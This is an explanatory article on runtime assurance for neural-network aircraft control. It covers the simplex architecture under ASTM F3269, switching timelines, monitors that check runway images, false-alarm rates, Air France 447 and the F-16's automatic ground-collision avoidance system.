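Switching to a trusted system is the idea behind the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, described it as "using simplicity to control complexity", as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. ASTM International, a standards organisation, adapted the idea for aviation in 2017. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually goes by its number, F3269. It is mainly for drones but can also apply to aircraft with pilots. It divides the system into five parts:

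| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work; may be a neural network |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and selects the source of control |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe if the complex function misbehaves |

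Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all have to reach level A, but the network does not. Developers can then apply DO-178C where it works best, to short programs with readable requirements. ASTM also hopes developers can update the network without repeating much of the certification.

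The protection works only in conditions where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can correct it:

coverage = (conditions the monitors cover) ∩ (conditions the recovery functions cover)

Suppose the monitors cover 95% of a drone's planned operations and the recovery functions also cover 95%. If the gaps don't overlap, both work in only 90%. ASTM requires designers to keep the system out of the other 10%.

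### One switch, step by step

Imagine that a learned autopilot must keep a small aircraft at least 500 feet above the ground. Because of an error, it starts to descend at 50 feet per second. With invented but plausible delays, the switch to a conventional autopilot goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor reads the height five times a second and waits for three low readings in a row | 0.6 s | 30 ft |
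| Decision | It selects a recovery function and confirms that it is available | 0.2 s | 10 ft |
| Transfer | The switch connects the recovery function, and the control surfaces start to move | 0.4 s | 20 ft |
| Recovery | A pull-up at about 0.3 g stops the descent | 5 s | 125 ft |
| Total | | 6.2 s | 185 ft |

The process therefore has to start at 685 feet. ASTM calls this height the trigger threshold and the 500-foot limit a predefined bound. If the aircraft goes below the bound, the protection has failed.

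At twice the descent rate, the aircraft loses 120 feet during the delays instead of 60, and 500 feet during the pull-up instead of 125. The process would have to start at 1,120 feet. If designers used that height for every descent, the monitor would interrupt ordinary flight at 1,000 feet. If they instead recalculated the threshold from the current descent rate, the protection would also depend on measuring that rate.

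If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft climbs through 685 feet, the network may resume the same descent, and control may pass back and forth every few seconds. ASTM advises designers to prevent this "chattering". Here, the monitor could wait until the aircraft reaches 900 feet before returning control. The transfer must also be smooth, since a backup that assumes level wings could jolt an aircraft that the network had put into a steep turn.

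*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this abrupt switch with a filter that corrects commands gradually. The filter avoids the jolt, but it can hide a faulty network from the crew, because the aircraft keeps flying acceptably while the filter corrects the network's commands more and more.

Both methods usually require engineers to verify the safe response in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with checks during operation. The system accepts a new command only if a safe plan would still exist afterwards, and otherwise continues with the last plan that passed the check. In simulation, this method kept groups of F-16s apart even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends on accurate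 position measurements and an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

### Detecting an unfamiliar image

A height limit is easy to check because an aircraft can measure its height. Checking whether a camera image is too unfamiliar for a network is much harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three kinds of runtime monitor for a network that finds runways:

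- A conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain.
- An image monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these values was very rare in the training data.
- A model monitor uses the network's internal values. Developers record these values for correct detections in training and draw boxes around them. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

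The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 artificial images. The network got 20.2% of them wrong by missing the runway, placing its outline badly or reporting a false one. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitors in use | Share of wrong answers rejected | Share of right answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
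| Conditions only | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image only | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model only | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the images. Discarding 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. This comparison slightly understates the value of the conditions monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the domain even if the network gets them right. A pilot who relied on the accepted images would still get a wrong answer more than one time in six. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

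The image monitor did better when the researchers degraded the images. It caught every error in images with mild noise, but only because it rejected 99.8% of those images. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, it caught 16% of the errors.

A newer monitor also uses the network's internal values. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke the internal values of a landing network into 512 recurring patterns. Some correspond to runway edges or markings, others to the visual style of a particular simulator. The monitor accepts an image if enough of 34 selected patterns are present. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scores the one with the runway higher 96% of the time.

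This result is promising, but the test was easy. The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping the runway out, whereas a landing system must also handle runways that are partly hidden. The network's median error on ordinary test images was 1.9 pixels, but a minority of difficult images raised the average to 4.4. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether the monitor rejects those difficult images, and rejecting them would matter more to a pilot than rejecting images with no runway.

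Setting a monitor to catch nearly every fault usually causes many more false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports that, for a monitor that detects damaged drone propellers, catching 80% of the damage meant false alarms in 20% of healthy cases. Catching 90% meant false alarms in 46%, and catching 95% meant 69%. The paper also reports catching 81–93% of the damage with only 5% false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

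Developers can instead set the acceptable miss rate in advance. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) did this for a system that warns test pilots of dangerous manoeuvres, and in simulation the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But the developers had only 50 unsafe flights, too few for this kind of method to guarantee a miss rate below about 2% unless it alerts constantly. The warnings also came only a quarter of a second before the failure, which is enough time for an automatic response but not for a pilot to react.

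### Fewer than two alarms in 100

A monitor with the same error rates as the go-around aid in the earlier example (95% of real cases caught, false alarms on 5% of the others) does even worse when real cases are rarer. If only one approach in 1,000 is outside a landing system's domain, 100,000 approaches give the following results:

| | Approaches | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
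| Inside the domain | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.1%. Better detection would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 bad approaches would still raise 4,995 false alarms. If every alarm triggered a go-around, about one approach in 20 would end in one, many times the usual rate.

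One remedy is to check several frames before raising the alarm. Suppose the 5% error rates apply to single frames, and the monitor checks ten frames per approach and raises an alarm if it flags at least six. If its errors are independent from frame to frame, a normal approach causes a false alarm about three times in a million, and nearly every alarm is real.

Persistent errors undo nearly all of this improvement. If a low sun makes the monitor flag every frame on 4% of normal approaches, and 4% of bad approaches look normal throughout, 100,000 approaches still produce 3,996 false alarms and 96 real ones, even though the vote removes the isolated errors. The share of alarms that are real rises only from 1.9% to 2.3%. At ten frames a second, the vote also takes a second, during which an airliner on approach covers about 70 metres.

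### When protection adds a hazard

A crew that gets more than 50 false alarms for every real one has good reason to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait before it responds, but this also delays its response to real hazards. Uber's one-second delay, which Macrae gives as an example of sensitivity smoothing, had this effect.

Limits on authority can prevent a manoeuvre that the aircraft needs. In a level turn, the radius is

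*r* = *v*² ÷ (*g* × tan φ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 60 metres per second, an aircraft turns with a radius of about 370 metres at 45 degrees of bank and 790 metres at 25 degrees. If a ridge blocks the way 500 metres ahead, a 25-degree limit meant to stop wild commands from a network makes it impossible to turn away in time. Conventional limits involve the same compromise. When an Airbus A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, its software protected it from stalling but also weakened the captain's last nose-up commands.

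A backup that rarely acts can look like a waste of money or weight. Uber relied on human operators to intervene in emergencies in its test cars, but it cut their number from two per car to one about five months before the fatal crash. Macrae notes that the remaining operator was looking away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that Uber had no system for checking operators' attention. The Volvo's own braking system was also off, so little was left to compensate for mistakes by either the network or the operator.

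A monitor can also fail when the network does. The model monitor for runways caught 20% of the errors on ordinary test images but only 6% on the noisiest ones, because noise also distorts the internal values the monitor uses. The monitor checks only runways that the network has reported, so it can't detect when the network misses one.

### Air France 447: a crew as the fallback

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The flight computers detected that the readings were unreliable, disconnected the autopilot and changed to a control mode without the usual stall protection. In F3269's terms, the monitor and the switch worked, and the crew was the recovery function.

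The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft level by holding a normal pitch and power setting. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

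An input check then made the situation more confusing. The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack sensors, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The check had a sensible purpose, but it stopped the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, the warning started again, which made the right action seem wrong.

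This was conventional software, and a learned system that hands control to the crew could fail in the same way. ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot backed up first by a conventional system and then by the pilot. The conditions that make a network fail, such as ice, glare or heavy turbulence, are likely to make flying harder for the pilot who takes over. To count a pilot as a backup, designers have to show that an average crew can take over in those conditions, at night and without warning.

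### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a conventional limit with a good record. It protects F-16 pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its readable software monitors the pilot, who takes the place of the complex function.

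Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft after entering service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Both counts are several years old.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the design priorities of Auto GCAS, in order, as do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Doing no harm means, among other things, that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025). The second priority matters because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, which removes its protection.

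The developers of Auto GCAS had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their comfort and rate their anxiety. This gave the latest moment at which pilots would still consider an automatic recovery premature. The nuisance budget is the time between that moment and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery can still clear the ground. A recovery that starts within this period avoids the ground without annoying the pilot. Earlier designs used height above the ground, which is a poor measure of urgency because an aircraft may descend 50 feet in a second in a gentle descent and 600 feet in a steep dive.

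Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helps the pilot anticipate it but could also help a pilot deliberately fly closer to the ground.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, proposes using existing autopilots to bring such systems to light aircraft. It describes low nuisance rates in 53 test flights totaling 61.3 hours. Even with no false activations, a test that short could show only that the true rate is below about one in 20 hours, at 95% confidence. An ordinary autopilot also can't pull up at 5 g, so the recovery has to start earlier, which makes it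 harder to keep the nuisance rate within its limit.

### Can simple limits make up for an opaque network?

The argument for simple limits is that if a trusted program will stop a dangerous descent in time, nobody needs to know why the network commanded it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes this approach as the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models: A Neuro-Symbolic Agenda for Testing, Verification, and Runtime Assurance* (2026) also recommends it where full verification is not feasible.

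The argument is strong for flight control, because limits on height, speed and bank angle concern the aircraft, and engineers can check them without interpreting the network. The protection must still be extremely reliable. If a learned controller makes a potentially catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that catches 95% of these mistakes still lets one through every 20,000 hours. To reduce that to one in a billion hours, the protection may miss only one mistake in a million. This level of reliability is a demanding but familiar target for a height limit with duplicated sensors, and none of the image monitors comes close to it. ASTM also warns designers not to use the architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

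For perception, the main objection is that there may be no simpler trusted system. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by specialists from manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, accepts simplex monitoring if it can detect and stop bad behaviour quickly enough. But a separate monitor works only if conventional avionics data are enough to check the function, and manufacturers want machine learning partly for tasks that conventional technology cannot perform. A requirement to classify 93% of images correctly also gives a monitor no way to detect whether the current image has been misclassified.

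The institute suggests checking instead that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from everything around it, perhaps using ADS-B. ADS-B would work only for traffic that broadcasts its position, and a camera is least necessary for detecting that traffic.

The objection applies more to detecting an error than to recovering from one. For most of an approach, a camera-based landing system can climb away when its output is in doubt, without needing a view of the runway, but the error must first be detected. A false runway may conflict with the satellite position, but if a traffic detector misses a glider, it outputs an empty sky, which is also the correct output for most frames. There is no out-of-range value to clip, voting over more frames will not help if the error persists, and no alarm activates the backup. The safety nets for collision avoidance do not help either, because they need a table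 of correct answers. The remaining options are to add another kind of sensor, such as radar, or to restrict flights to airspace where every aircraft must carry a transponder.
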